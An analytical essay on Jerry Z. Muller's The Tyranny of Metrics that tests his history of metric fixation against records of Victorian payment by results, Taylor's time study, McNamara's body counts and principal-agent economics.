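# Jerry Z. Muller's history of metric fixation, from payment by results to Goodhart's law

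## Muller's book and the history it tells

*The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018) is a short book by the American historian Jerry Z. Muller about using numbers to judge and reward people's work. Muller argues that schools, hospitals, police forces, armies and companies have come to trust standardised scores over the judgment of experienced people, and that this often does harm. He traces the habit back to Victorian Britain. This history matters to his case because, if such schemes have gone wrong in much the same way since 1862, a record of success cannot explain their popularity today.

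Muller had written mainly on capitalism and conservatism before he became chair of the history department at the Catholic University of America in Washington. In an account of the book's origin for the website Rorotoko, Muller (2018) recalls that requests for statistics about the department took more and more of his time from research, teaching and mentoring. The university kept hiring data specialists to process the answers, and much of the resulting information "was read by no one". He found this "irritating, not shattering". *Foes of Judgment*, Gary Saul Morson's review for *The American Scholar*, points to an older influence, Muller's mentor Robert K. Merton, the sociologist of unintended consequences.

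Muller's name for the habit is metric fixation. In *The Argument in a Nutshell*, the book's first chapter, he defines it by three beliefs:

- Numerical indicators, built from standardised data, can and should take the place of judgment that people gain through experience and talent.
- Publishing the indicators guarantees that institutions do what they exist to do. This is what advocates mean by accountability.
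- Rewards and penalties tied to the indicators are the best way to motivate people, whether the reward is money or a place in a ranking.

Muller reserves the term "metric fixation" for "the persistence of these beliefs despite their unintended negative consequences". Because the definition requires harm, a hospital that counts infections and brings them down does not suffer from metric fixation, whatever its managers believe. A historian who applies the term to a past episode therefore has to show that the use of numbers did harm and that people carried on regardless.

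Muller also says that "accountable" can mean either responsible or "capable of being counted". He thinks advocates of accountability conflate the two, so that an institution that cannot put its work into figures starts to look irresponsible.

Muller begins his history with payment by results in English schools, which the politician Robert Lowe proposed in 1862. He continues with Frederick Taylor's scientific management in American factories, the school efficiency movement of the 1910s, Robert McNamara's body counts in Vietnam, and the business schools that from the 1950s trained managers to run any kind of organisation. He then turns to principal-agent theory (the economics of motivating people whose effort is hard to observe), New Public Management (the movement that brought targets and business methods into public services) and No Child Left Behind, the American school-testing law of 2001.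 He covers all this in fewer than forty pages of the 2019 paperback, and the chapter that opens with Lowe takes up about ten.

### The essay of 2015 and the book of 2018

Muller had told most of this story three years earlier in an essay for *The American Interest*, "The Costs of Accountability", and parts of it went into the book almost unchanged. In the essay he wrote that "accountability mania" truncates the range of an organisation's goals. The agricultural economist Rolf Mueller (2018), in *Book Review*, quotes the same sentence from the book, where "metric fixation" has replaced "accountability mania". In the essay Muller called the whole phenomenon the "culture of accountability" or, more sharply, the cult of accountability.

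In 2015 Muller began with Taylor, and wrote that the later trends "began in the corporate sector" and quickly spread beyond it. His 2018 book starts with Lowe, about half a century before Taylor, and says the idea of paying organisations outside the market for measured performance "seems to have occurred first to policymakers in Victorian Britain". He is right to hedge, since one earlier case would overturn the claim. The earliest case is now a government paying for a public service rather than a business practice. Muller narrows the gap between the two versions by presenting Lowe as a man who wanted schools to follow market principles, so commerce remains the source of the idea, though no longer of the first practice.

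Along with Lowe, Muller introduces a critic, the poet and school inspector Matthew Arnold, and he promises readers a critic like Arnold at each later "wave". The term "wave" implies recurrence, which doesn't require Lowe to have influenced Taylor or Taylor to have influenced McNamara, and Rolf Mueller accordingly calls the three men precursors. Kip Sullivan, a lawyer who writes on health policy, instead reads the history as contagion. In *Obsessive Measurement Disorder*, Sullivan (2019) calls Taylor "a very important Typhoid Mary" and traces the spread from him to American business by the 1950s, the military by the 1960s, other government agencies by the 1980s, and medicine by the late 1990s. This account omits Lowe and is closer to the 2015 essay than to the book Sullivan is reviewing.

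Similar cases are enough to support the recurrence reading, but the contagion reading requires proof of who learned from whom. Muller's material fits recurrence better. The obvious exception is McNamara, who himself carried his methods from Harvard Business School to the Ford Motor Company and then to the Pentagon.

In 2015 Muller cited only the law of the social psychologist Donald Campbell, who warned that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the more corruption it attracts. The 2018 book also cites the law of the British economist Charles Goodhart, which Muller treats as a variation on Campbell's.

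### Why metrics spread

Muller asks why organisations keep adopting practices that, on his account, so often disappoint, and he gives several answers. In the 2015 essay he starts with the distrust of institutions that arose in America in the 1960s, on both the left and the right. People who distrust those in charge prefer a number to an official's opinion, because a number looks impersonal and anyone can read it. Fear of lawsuits also leads organisations to prefer numbers, because they want a record of objective grounds for any decision they may have to defend in court.

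Muller argues that in a society with a settled upper class, the people at the top trust one another and feel sure of their own judgment, having absorbed from their families some sense of how to govern. Where elites are open and changing, new arrivals feel less secure and look for criteria that seem objective. Callahan's review, also titled *The Tyranny of Metrics*, quotes the book's term for them, "neophyte elites". Executives who move between unrelated organisations have a related problem. They lack the detailed knowledge that a career in one place would have given them, and standardised figures offer them a way to understand the organisation they are running.

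Cost is another motive. The economist William Baumol observed in 1966 that technology keeps raising productivity in manufacturing but does much less for fields such as the arts, where the performer's work is itself the product. As goods become cheaper, services like teaching and medicine become relatively more expensive, even without any waste. The public notices the cost and demands efficiency. The last factor is the electronic spreadsheet of the early 1980s, which made figures easy to tabulate and manipulate. Muller quotes the journalist Steven Levy, who wrote in 1984 that the spreadsheet was also "a worldview".

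These suggestions are reasonable, and most of them fit the late twentieth century well but the longer history badly. Distrust dating from the 1960s and software dating from the 1980s cannot explain what Lowe did in 1862 or what Taylor did around 1911. Of the causes on the list, the wish to control costs applies most easily to these earlier cases, and Muller says that Lowe meant partly to save money.

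An older and more general explanation was available to him in Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers*, published in 1995 and reissued in 2020. Porter, a historian of science, argues that quantitative methods enjoy such prestige because officials turn to numbers when outsiders press them to justify themselves. This reverses the usual explanation, that the methods worked in natural science and other fields copied them. Numbers appeal most to unelected officials, he argues, because a decision based on them has "at least the appearance of being fair and impersonal". Two of the American agencies he studies, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, each produced cost-benefit analyses that favoured its own interests. In Victorian England, he finds, actuaries and accountants resisted official standards to protect the standing of their own expert judgment. He also finds that numbers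 matter less than outsiders suppose among high-energy physicists, who know and trust one another.

Muller cites Porter in the essay, and the two agree on a good deal, including that trust and numbers can substitute for each other. But Muller thinks the belief in metrics is a mistake that persists despite the evidence against it, and so has "elements of a cult". On Porter's account, numbers can be useful to an agency even if they improve nothing, because they protect it from the charge of arbitrariness. If Porter is right, agencies will keep using a metric even after proof that it has failed to improve schools or hospitals, and their doing so is not a sign of irrationality.

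Stefan Collini, a Cambridge literary scholar whom Muller had quoted in 2015, goes further in a 2018 review for the *London Review of Books*. He argues that Muller's attention to absurdities hides the question of who is using metrics on whom, and that managers use them to control professionals whose work they do not fully understand. Collini also thinks declining trust is not a deep enough explanation. He sees hostility towards the professions among people who suspect that doctors, teachers and academics have a nicer life than they do. He offers no historical evidence for this resentment, and it would be hard to find evidence that distinguished it from ordinary impatience with poor service. His point about control is stronger. Muller leaves some room for it, since he says on Rorotoko that the book explains, among other things, why "some people have an interest in promoting" metric fixation.

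### Cookbooks, planners and practical knowledge

Muller's history draws on a theory of knowledge from the conservative philosopher Michael Oakeshott, the economist Friedrich Hayek, the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, and the anthropologist James C. Scott, who describes his own leanings as anarchist. They distinguish knowledge that people can write down as rules from tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that comes only with experience. Oakeshott's example is the cookbook. It can tell a reader to beat an egg or whisk a mixture, but only someone who has spent time in a kitchen knows how to do it and when to stop. Oakeshott used the term rationalism for the error of mistaking the recipe for the whole of cooking. People make this error easily because recipes are precise and practical knowledge looks like mere opinion.

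Hayek argued that the facts that matter in an economy, such as what a particular customer wants or which machine is idle, are scattered among many people, and no planner can collect them. A competitive market lets people act on what they know and discover uses for things that nobody had foreseen. Central planning wastes this knowledge and prevents such discoveries. Muller applies the argument to organisations, where targets fixed in advance narrow the goals that people may pursue and leave no room for new ones that turn out to be worthwhile. In a passage that Callahan quotes, he compares modern targets with Soviet production quotas, saying that schools now meet targets by graduating pupils with minimal skills, just as factory managers met quotas with shoddy goods. He also takes from Scott the point that metrics gain impartiality and precision "at the cost of accuracy".

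This shows that a measure leaves something out, but not that the judgment it leaves out was any good. In *On Metrics*, the physicist Chad Orzel objects that personal judgment, with no data to check it, has let bias take hold in universities. Critics say student evaluations are unfair to teachers from underrepresented groups, and Orzel notes that they can make this criticism because researchers have measured the bias.

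Muller praises an American project in which doctors followed a five-step checklist when inserting central lines, the tubes that carry medicine into a large vein, and hospitals published their infection rates. Chivers (2018), in *What counts, and what gets counted*, reports that infections fell by 66 per cent in hospitals that adopted the procedure. Muller attributes the success to metrics that fit the doctors' professional ethos. Chivers replies that many clinicians at first opposed the checklist as an affront to their autonomy, and that the infections were commonly thought inevitable. In this case, a written procedure worked better than clinicians' own judgment. That is compatible with Muller's theory, since he had conceded in 2015 that checklists and pooled data are often better than one practitioner's experience, but the concession leaves him without a general rule for when to prefer tacit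 knowledge.

In a review for the Cato Institute, Pierre Lemieux turns the Hayekian argument against Muller from the free-market side. A barber's profit, he argues, shows whether customers value the haircut. A government department funded by taxes has no price to show this, so taxpayers need some metric, however imperfect, and the more government does, the more metrics there will be. Muller also notes that public bodies lack a price mechanism, but he sees this as a reason business methods fit them badly, while Lemieux concludes that they cannot avoid measurement.

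### The evidence, and what metrics replaced

Muller's first evidence that metrics have spread is the frequency of certain words in print. Google's Ngram Viewer counts how often a term appears each year in a large collection of scanned books. He reports in the essay that "accountability" starts to climb around 1965 and steepens after 1985, when "metrics" also rises sharply. Sullivan repeated the exercise and got the same curves. He then tried other words, and one result should have made him more cautious. "Automobile" rises from nothing just before 1900, peaks around 1940, and by 2000 has fallen back to its level of 1910, although Americans owned far more cars by then. Writers had come to prefer other words. A practice can also exist before the words for it become common, as when Lowe paid schools by results long before anyone spoke of performance indicators. The graphs therefore show when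 the vocabulary spread, but not how many organisations tied rewards to numbers in any given year, or whether their share grew.

The rest of the evidence consists of cases, which Muller calls "suggestive rather than definitive". Rolf Mueller cannot tell how Muller chose them and complains that the book pays too little attention to the benefits of metrics. Callahan, who admires the book, finds some chapters skimpy, with five pages on the military and four on philanthropy. Collini says that Muller does not engage with the technical literature, and that specialists in it would probably give a more favourable account. Muller's cases show how a target can go wrong, but showing that targets *usually* do would require counting the successes too.

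Few reviewers dwell on the history. *Numbers Games* (Best, 2018) summarises the book as an argument about people who chase good scores at the expense of their institution's goals, and Sullivan accepts the historical account as it stands. Donald Roth makes the most pointed complaint in *Fixing Metric Fixation*, a review first published in 2019. Roth thinks that Muller leaves out context and at times makes hubris look like the only cause of metric fixation. He writes that in the early twentieth century government was rapidly becoming more complex, and nepotism, cronyism and corruption were rife in many public institutions. Reformers turned to numbers partly because personal judgment had served the public badly or was no longer adequate. Roth agrees with Muller that metrics flourish where trust is low, but adds that institutions sometimes deserve the distrust.

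Muller had conceded part of this in 2015. He wrote that the suspicion that public bodies serve their own employees was "sometimes well-founded", and that accountability had been an understandable response to time-serving in schools and police departments. He also sees a place for both judgment and numbers. In the essay he wrote that measured data can be "a useful counterpoint to subjective judgment", and in a passage of the book that Collini quotes he says that "measurement demands judgment". Someone has to decide whether to measure, what to measure and what to do with the result, and no further metric can settle those questions. This answers readers who think he opposes measurement, but it is a weaker reply to Roth, whose reformers doubted the people who would be doing the judging.

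## What the records show about Victorian schools, Taylor's workplaces and McNamara's war

### Robert Lowe and the Revised Code

Muller's definition of metric fixation requires both harm and persistence. Payment by results is the easiest of his episodes to check for both, because the inspectors who examined the pupils also sent the government regular reports. Muller covers it briefly in the chapter that Barnes & Noble reprints. He writes that Lowe turned to the schools after reforming company law. Under the scheme Muller describes, an inspector tested every pupil in reading, writing and arithmetic, and the school lost "a small sum" for each one who failed or was absent.

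The scheme grew out of a royal commission that the government appointed in 1858, under the Duke of Newcastle, to find ways of extending "sound and cheap" schooling to all classes. *The Newcastle Report* (1861) concluded that no more than a quarter of the children received a good education. The commissioners thought teachers aimed too high and focused on the older pupils, so many children left unable to read or do sums intelligently. Inspectors looked mainly at the top classes and the general state of a school, and could not test each child. The commissioners therefore recommended examining every child in every grant-aided school every year, with the teacher's prospects depending largely on the results.

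The idea of paying for results predates Lowe. Rapple (1994), in *Payment by Results*, lists several precedents. From 1846 the pay of apprentice teachers, and of the teachers who trained them, depended on a yearly examination. In 1853 the government made a grant for pupils conditional on a set proportion of them passing a test, though inspectors lacked the time to apply the rule consistently. These precedents are consistent with Muller's claim of a Victorian origin, but they move the date back at least sixteen years.

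Lowe defended his plan in the House of Commons on 13 February 1862, in a speech preserved in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. He had to explain why inspectors reported good teaching of reading in 90 per cent of schools when the commission thought that only a quarter of children learned properly. He said the inspectors had graded the teaching rather than what the children learned. He read out a letter from an opponent whose school had tried the new examination. Of the pupils aged nine to fourteen, three could read and none could write, yet the inspector had called the school fairly efficient. This is one anecdote chosen by an advocate of the plan, but it is awkward for Muller's argument because the test exposed a failure that an experienced judge had missed.

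Lowe also had an administrative problem. His department sent money by post to more than 16,000 apprentice teachers and nearly 9,000 qualified ones, and corresponded with the managers of almost 10,000 schools. He wanted to pay each school's managers a single sum instead. He would then be unable to follow the money, so he needed another way to check that the managers had spent it well, and the only one he saw was to examine the pupils. The historian John Hurt, whom Rapple quotes, doubts that officials could have solved such problems without some objective test.

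The commissioners had proposed one grant for attendance and another for examination results. Lowe wanted all the money to depend on the examination. He argued that if half of it were safe, a school would let its top class earn part of the rest and make no further effort. He said that the government had to "enlist hope and fear". By May, when the Revised Code took effect, he had made some concessions.

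### What a failure cost

Under the Code a day school earned 4 shillings a year for each pupil in average attendance. It could claim another 8 shillings for every pupil over six who had attended more than 200 morning or afternoon sessions, but it lost 2 shillings and 8 pence of this for each failure in reading, writing or arithmetic. (A pound was 20 shillings, and a shilling 12 pence.) Take a school with an average attendance of 100, where 80 pupils are eligible for examination and fail 60 of their 240 tests between them:

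- 100 pupils at 4s: £20
- 80 eligible pupils at 8s: £32
- 60 failures at 2s 8d: a loss of £8

The school receives £44 out of a possible £52. The example leaves out infants under six, who earned a separate grant without an examination.

A single failure cost a school only "a small sum", but up to two thirds of the grant for a fully eligible pupil depended on the examination. The average certificated teacher earned £8 a month in 1861, and many managers paid their teachers a low fixed salary plus some or all of the grant. If an eligible child missed the examination, the school lost the full 8 shillings. Rapple quotes an inspector's report from 1865, during a scarlatina epidemic, which describes children coming to be examined with bandaged throats and peeling skin. The inspector found the mother of one sick boy crying outside the door.

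Lowe had told the Commons that he could not promise economy, only that "if it is not efficient it shall be cheap". The Code saved money at first. The total grant fell from £813,441 in 1861 to £636,806 in 1865, although attendance rose every year. Spending then began to rise again.

### Arnold, Temple and the reading book

Arnold attacked the plan in *Fraser's Magazine* in March 1862. He compared the inspectors to generals ordered only to check the men's cartridge boxes while fever threatened the camp and the army marched the wrong way. He wrote that a whole school might be failing while some of its pupils won prizes for reading and arithmetic. That same month, Frederick Temple, headmaster of Rugby School, wrote to *The Times* to support Lowe. Temple had almost always found that pupils knew little of the higher subjects because they had no grounding in the lower ones, and he expected that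 concentrating on the basics would improve everything else. Much of this disagreement was about whether a child who passed the examination could really read.

Pupils who passed the reading test often could not read. The Code entitled them to read from a book already in use at the school, so teachers chose a short one and drilled it all year. When one inspector told fluent readers to shut the book, they carried on without it. Arnold described the test in detail in his inspection report for 1869, printed with his *General Report for the Year 1867*. Some books for the third of the six grades had fewer than fifty pages of prose. The pupil read aloud from one of those pages, then wrote down a sentence from the same lesson as it was dictated a few words at a time. In Arnold's district that year, 6 per cent failed in reading, 7.7 per cent in writing and 20 per cent in arithmetic. He thought this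 order roughly matched how hard each subject was to teach by rote.

Schools also cut back on subjects the grant did not cover. Many reduced or dropped geography, grammar and history, and one inspector complained that the official minimum had become the most that teachers aimed for. When the government offered money for such subjects in 1867, many teachers who had said they had no time for them began to find time. Arnold was not impressed by the results. He met a class that knew the early history of England in great detail, but only one of its pupils had heard of the battle of Waterloo.

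Rapple also found a good deal of gaming in the reports. Some teachers entered able children at too low a level, since an easy pass earned as much as a hard one. Inspectors heard that slower pupils had been told to stay at home. Teachers copied the arithmetic questions and sent them to friends whose schools the inspector had yet to visit. One later recalled that they had thought this perfectly fair. In 1879 an inspector caught pupils copying in 46 of the 210 departments he visited.

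The same reports contain evidence for Lowe. Several inspectors wrote that teachers now took trouble over the younger and slower children they had previously ignored, although other inspectors saw teachers neglect children who had no hope of passing. Arnold's colleague Bowstead thought that the Code had made little difference to his best schools, harmed the large group in the middle and improved the worst. Arnold doubted that the worst schools had improved. He argued that the real trouble there was that children came irregularly and left early, and that it was easier to fine the teachers than to change that.

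Arnold was not a neutral witness, and he was inconsistent about the scores. In 1867 he cited a rise in his district's failure rate, from 11.9 to 13 per cent, as a sign that teaching had declined. By 1869 the rate had fallen to 11.3 per cent, and he called the passes in reading and writing largely an illusion. His account of the reading book is better evidence because it explains how a child could pass without being able to read, whether the failure rate rose or fell.

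Nobody can say with confidence whether basic literacy improved. Arnold pointed out that a fair comparison needed someone who had known the same district for at least five or six years before 1862 as well as after it. The commission's "one-fourth" cannot serve as a baseline because it came from inspectors' general impressions of a good education, not from a test like the later one.

Arnold was more moderate in 1869 than his place in Muller's history suggests. He wrote that nobody questioned "the advantage of an individual grant-rewarded examination", and he thought the commission had been right to propose one. He objected that too much money depended on it. He suggested cutting the examination grant from 8 shillings to 6 and using the 2 shillings saved, plus 1 more, for a new 3-shilling grant to schools that the inspector found intelligently taught. The proposal is close to Muller's own view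 that numbers should assist judgment and not replace it.

For almost thirty years officials mostly responded to criticism by paying for more things. They added subjects in 1867 and 1875, and a "merit grant" for better work in 1882. Muller describes modern organisations doing the same, adding measures when the existing ones disappoint. But in 1890 the government replaced the separate payments for reading, writing and arithmetic with one grant, let the inspector choose between two rates, and required individual tests for only a third of pupils. From 1895 inspectors could make occasional surprise visits to good schools instead of examining them annually, and the system ended in 1897. Payment by results fits Muller's definition of metric fixation well, because the government continued it for decades after inspectors had documented its harm. But the historian D. W. Sylvester warns against judging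 Lowe by the standards of a century later, and Lowe was responding to a real failure that the old inspections had not fixed.

### Taylor's stopwatch and the pig iron

Frederick Taylor believed that factory workers deliberately held back their output, partly because they expected the employer to cut the rate for each piece if they worked faster. The employer could not argue with them, because only the workers knew how long a job took. Taylor's remedy was time study. An observer broke a job into small movements, timed each with a stopwatch, removed the unnecessary ones and added an allowance for rest and delay. The total became the standard time.

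Taylor then tied pay to the standard. In an 1895 paper he described a lathe job for which the shop had paid 50 cents a piece when men finished four or five a day. He decided that ten were possible and set a differential piece rate. A man who finished ten good pieces received 35 cents for each, or $3.50, while a man who finished nine received 25 cents for each, or $2.25. The tenth piece therefore added $1.25 to a man's pay, which gave workers a much stronger reason to reach the target than to pass it.

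Muller is more interested in what happened to the workers' knowledge. In his 2015 essay for The American Interest, he describes Taylorism as an attempt to replace what workmen knew implicitly with methods that managers planned and controlled. Taylor likewise said he wanted managers to collect the traditional knowledge of the trades and turn it into written rules. Oakeshott later mocked this project with his example of the cookbook.

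Taylor's famous example concerns the loading of pig iron, although Muller says he analysed its production. At the Bethlehem steelworks in Pennsylvania, labourers carried bars of about 92 pounds each up a plank and into a railway car. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), Taylor wrote that the men had been loading 12½ long tons a day each, and that his study showed a first-class man could load about 47½. A labourer whom he called Schmidt agreed to work exactly as instructed and reached the new figure. His output nearly quadrupled, while his pay rose by about 60 per cent, from $1.15 to $1.85 a day. Taylor added that only about one man in eight in the gang was strong enough to do this, so the figure applies to selected workers and doesn't show how much an ordinary one could load with better methods.

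In a 1974 article, Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni compared the story with surviving records and concluded that Taylor had embellished it heavily. The standard was also less scientific than he made it sound, because it depended on a chosen allowance for rest and delays. His assistants timed strong men loading at full speed for a short while, scaled the result up to a full day and took off roughly 40 per cent. A different allowance would have produced a different standard for a day's work.

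The term "scientific management" was in public use in 1910, a year before Muller says Taylor coined it. The lawyer Louis Brandeis and a group of engineers had adopted it for a case against higher railway freight rates. Brandeis argued that the railways could save money through better management, and newspapers took up the phrase. Taylor's 1911 book made it famous.

The date is a small error. A more serious problem is that the pig-iron story shows little of the damage that Muller's definition requires. The company wanted iron in railway cars, and a labourer could raise his tonnage only by loading more of it. Teachers, by contrast, could raise the pass rate without teaching anyone to read. Workers had other reasons to object to Taylor, including exhaustion and the loss of control over their work. He belongs in Muller's history as a source of the belief that managers can replace workers' judgment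 with measured standards, but his example is weak evidence that such standards corrupt what they measure.

### McNamara and the body count

In the same essay, Muller calls Robert McNamara an accountant who carried "the message of metrics" to the United States Army. Muller says that McNamara, as Secretary of Defense, championed the body count (the reported number of enemy dead) as a reliable measure of progress in Vietnam, although few generals in the field believed in it.

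McNamara's career fits this description. He taught accounting at Harvard Business School, and during the Second World War he joined Statistical Control, the office that tracked aircraft, crews and supplies for the Army Air Forces. In 1946 he and other veterans of the office joined the Ford Motor Company as a group. Ford had weak financial controls at the time. He became its president in 1960 and moved to the Pentagon weeks later.

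Progress in the war McNamara managed was hard to follow on a map. In a conventional war a commander can track the front line, but in South Vietnam American troops often took a place and then left it, and the enemy came back. General William Westmoreland's strategy from 1965 was attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the guerrillas could replace them. The number of enemy dead was therefore close to being the objective itself, so the army would have wanted an estimate of it whoever ran the Pentagon.

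Douglas Kinnard, a retired general who became a political scientist, asked army generals who had held command in Vietnam about the body count and published their answers in *The War Managers* (1977). Only 2 per cent considered it a valid way to judge progress, and 61 per cent said that units often inflated it. One blamed the exaggeration on the interest that people like McNamara took in the count. These answers support Muller, but the generals gave them after the war had gone badly, when a civilian's statistics were convenient to blame.

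The historian Gregory Daddis, a former army officer, gives a different account in *No Sure Victory* (2011). The body count was one item in an enormous reporting system that also covered captured weapons, defectors, open roads and the security of thousands of hamlets. Daddis argues that the command in Saigon collected more data than it could interpret and never settled which measures mattered. On this view, the army's problem was less that it fixated on one number than that it had no clear idea what it should learn from any of them.

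The pressure to produce a high body count was greatest in field units, where an officer's reputation could depend on it. In Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead in the Mekong Delta but captured only 748 weapons. The gap suggests that many of the dead were civilians. McNamara had left office in February 1968, so his enthusiasm for body counts cannot explain what the division did. Scott Gartner and Marissa Myers have shown that the army had already turned to counting enemy dead in Korea, once the front stopped moving.

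McNamara did not simply believe the figures either. By late 1966 his own analysts were arguing that the enemy started most of the fighting and could therefore control its losses, so attrition would not work. In their biography *McNamara at War* (2025), Philip and William Taubman portray him as privately doubting that the United States could win while continuing to defend the war in public. If they are right, a better measure would not have been enough to change the policy, because McNamara stayed with it even after his own analysts' figures indicated that it would fail. Muller's account of the inflated counts and McNamara's appetite for statistics is well supported, but he gives one man too much of the responsibility.

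### How far the episodes are connected

The best-documented link is Taylor's influence on American schools. Muller cites the economist Simon Patten, who demanded in 1911 that schools show results that could be "readily seen and measured". Two years later Franklin Bobbitt, an education professor in Chicago, explicitly applied Taylor's principles to city school systems. Raymond Callahan, a historian of education, traced the movement through school administrators' speeches and writings in *Education and the Cult of Efficiency* (1962). He thought administrators adopted the language of business largely because they were vulnerable to public criticism, a motive similar to the one Porter describes.

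Taylor's influence on Ford is real but harder to measure. Ford's engineers used time studies to divide up work on the assembly line, though Henry Ford denied owing anything to Taylor. The historian David Hounshell stresses that Taylor tried to make a given job more efficient, while Ford's engineers tried to replace the labour with machines. McNamara arrived at Ford with methods he had learned at Harvard and in the Air Forces. They concerned budgets and planning more than workers' movements, so Taylor's influence on Ford does not make McNamara a follower of Taylor.

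Historians can follow the spread of Lowe's scheme to Australia. An entry in DEHANZ, a dictionary of educational history in Australia and New Zealand, compares the English system with payment by results in the colony of Victoria. Schools there were generously funded and served a range of social classes, and nobody seems to have proposed the scheme as a way to save money. Connecting Lowe to Taylor would require an American engineer or school reformer who knew the Revised Code and borrowed from it, and Muller names no such person. The episodes may instead be alike because the people in charge lacked firsthand knowledge of the work. Lowe could not see what happened in 10,000 schools, Taylor's employers did not know how fast a job could be done, and McNamara was 8,000 miles from the fighting.

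## Principal-agent theory, New Public Management and studies of targets

Muller connects his account of corporations to his account of the public sector through the American business schools that trained general managers from the 1950s. In his essay for The American Interest, he writes that the schools once prepared students for particular industries but came to treat quantitative methods as the core of a manager's skill. He relies here on Rakesh Khurana's history, *From Higher Aims to Hired Hands* (2007). In an article for the Wharton business school's website, Muller (2018) calls the resulting outlook managerialism, the belief that all organisations are basically the same. On this view, a company executive can go on to run a university or a federal department. Such newcomers often hired consultants, who knew the organisation even less well and told them they couldn't manage what they couldn't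 measure.

Business-school economists then developed principal-agent theory, which Muller thinks expressed a general distrust of employees in abstract terms. The theory fits less neatly with the schools' earlier teaching than he implies, because the schools of the 1950s taught confidence in managers, while the economists began by doubting them. Khurana's title refers to this change. Schools that had hoped to make management a profession like medicine ended up teaching that executives are hired hands who will serve themselves unless their pay gives them a reason not to.

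### Principals, agents and the best bonus

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, describe an agency relationship as a contract in which one person (the principal) engages another (the agent) to perform a service and delegates some decisions to them. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can spend money on monitoring, which in their usage includes budget limits and pay schemes as well as observation. The agent may also spend money to reassure the principal, which they call bonding. Some of the agent's decisions will still differ from those the principal would have wanted, and the cost of that difference is the "residual loss". Agency costs are the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and the residual loss.

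The suspicion is much older than the 1960s. The paper opens with a 1776 passage in which Adam Smith says that company directors, who manage other people's money, will not watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. Jensen and Meckling do not recommend as much measurement as possible, because monitoring is itself a cost, and so an efficient firm accepts some residual loss. They add that the same problem exists in universities and government, but they analyse only the owners and top managers of companies.

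That restriction matters because a company has a share price. Executives may try to raise it in the short run, but investors also have reason to consider the firm's long-term profits, as Pierre Lemieux points out in his Cato Institute review. Universities and police forces have no share price, so anyone who applies the theory to them has to find a substitute.

The theory also gives an answer to how large a bonus should be. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out the standard model, in which the agent has one task and output depends partly on effort and partly on luck. The agent receives a salary plus a fraction b of output. A larger b encourages effort but also makes the agent's income depend more on luck, and an agent who dislikes risk has to be paid for bearing it. The best bonus rate is

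b = 1 / (1 + rcσ²)

where r is the agent's dislike of risk, c is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the amount of noise in the measure. If r = 2 and c = 1, the best rate is 1 when there is no noise, so the agent keeps the whole value of any extra output. It falls to one half when σ² is 0.5 and to one third when σ² is 1. In this last case a bonus rate of 1 would leave the two parties worse off together than no bonus at all, because the risk would cost more than the extra effort was worth. Even the simplest version of the theory therefore recommends weak incentives when the measure is unreliable.

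The formula assumes that pay rises steadily with output. Many real schemes pay out at a threshold instead, and Gibbons notes that an agent who has passed the threshold has no reason to continue. Taylor's differential piece rate also had a threshold, as did many targets that British governments later set for hospitals.

### Jobs with several tasks

Most jobs involve more than one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the American dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

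In an illustration with invented numbers, a teacher has ten hours to divide between tested skills and everything else, and the value of the work is the hours spent on the first multiplied by the hours spent on the second.

| Hours on tested skills | Hours on everything else | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

From the first row to the second, the time spent on tested skills rises by 80 per cent and the value of the work falls by 64 per cent. A school that looked only at the tests might count the change as a success.

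Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy their work up to a point, so they will work some hours for a fixed wage and divide them among tasks as the employer asks. Once the employer adds even a small bonus for one task, an hour on that task pays better than an hour on any other, so workers put all their effort into it. If another, unmeasured task is essential, the best bonus is therefore zero, even for workers who don't mind risk.

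This helps to explain why fixed pay is so common. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare franchised fast-food restaurants with company-owned ones. Franchisees own their businesses, pay at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties and keep the rest. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus, since a bonus might lead them to chase this month's sales and neglect the long-term value of a business they don't own.

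The case against a bonus depends on the agent's tasks competing for effort. If teaching the basics makes it easier to teach everything else, rewarding the basics becomes more attractive. Frederick Temple expected this benefit when he supported the Revised Code in 1862, while Matthew Arnold saw schools drop geography and history. The model cannot show who was right, because that depends on how teaching works.

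### Muller and the economists

Muller knows that economists have made this criticism themselves. He cites the MIT economist Robert Gibbons, who points out that a firm also benefits from work that is hard to measure, such as mentoring and teamwork. If it pays only for what it can measure, it may get less of what it needs. Gibbons is himself an agency theorist, and he builds the argument on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. He also draws on a 1975 article by the management scholar Steven Kerr, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", and admits to "continuing embarrassment" that the classic model cannot express Kerr's title.

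Gibbons gives the example of Sears car-repair shops, which paid mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary work, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. Gibbons also explains that a measure can track a goal closely and still be a poor basis for pay, depending on how people try to raise it once they are paid to do so. A division's earnings and its company's share price may move together because both rise in a boom, but a manager can raise this year's earnings by neglecting the future.

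Agency theorists do not always want numbers to replace judgment either. Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer well known for its piece rates, based about half of a worker's pay on a supervisor's assessment of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. Gibbons analyses such arrangements as agreements that no court can enforce. They last only if each side values its reputation enough to keep its word. Using judgment alongside numbers in this way is close to Muller's position. His criticism is fair to policymakers who adopted the simple model, or an even cruder version of it, but less fair to the theory as it stood by the time he wrote.

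Simple piece rates can work in some jobs. The economist Edward Lazear studied Safelite, an American company that switched its windscreen fitters from hourly wages to piece rates, and reported in 2000 that output per worker had risen by 44 per cent. About half of this came from the same people working harder, and much of the rest from a change in who worked there. Muller accepts that such pay suits repetitive individual work that offers little satisfaction of its own. Gibbons regards windscreen fitting as an unusually easy job to define and monitor.

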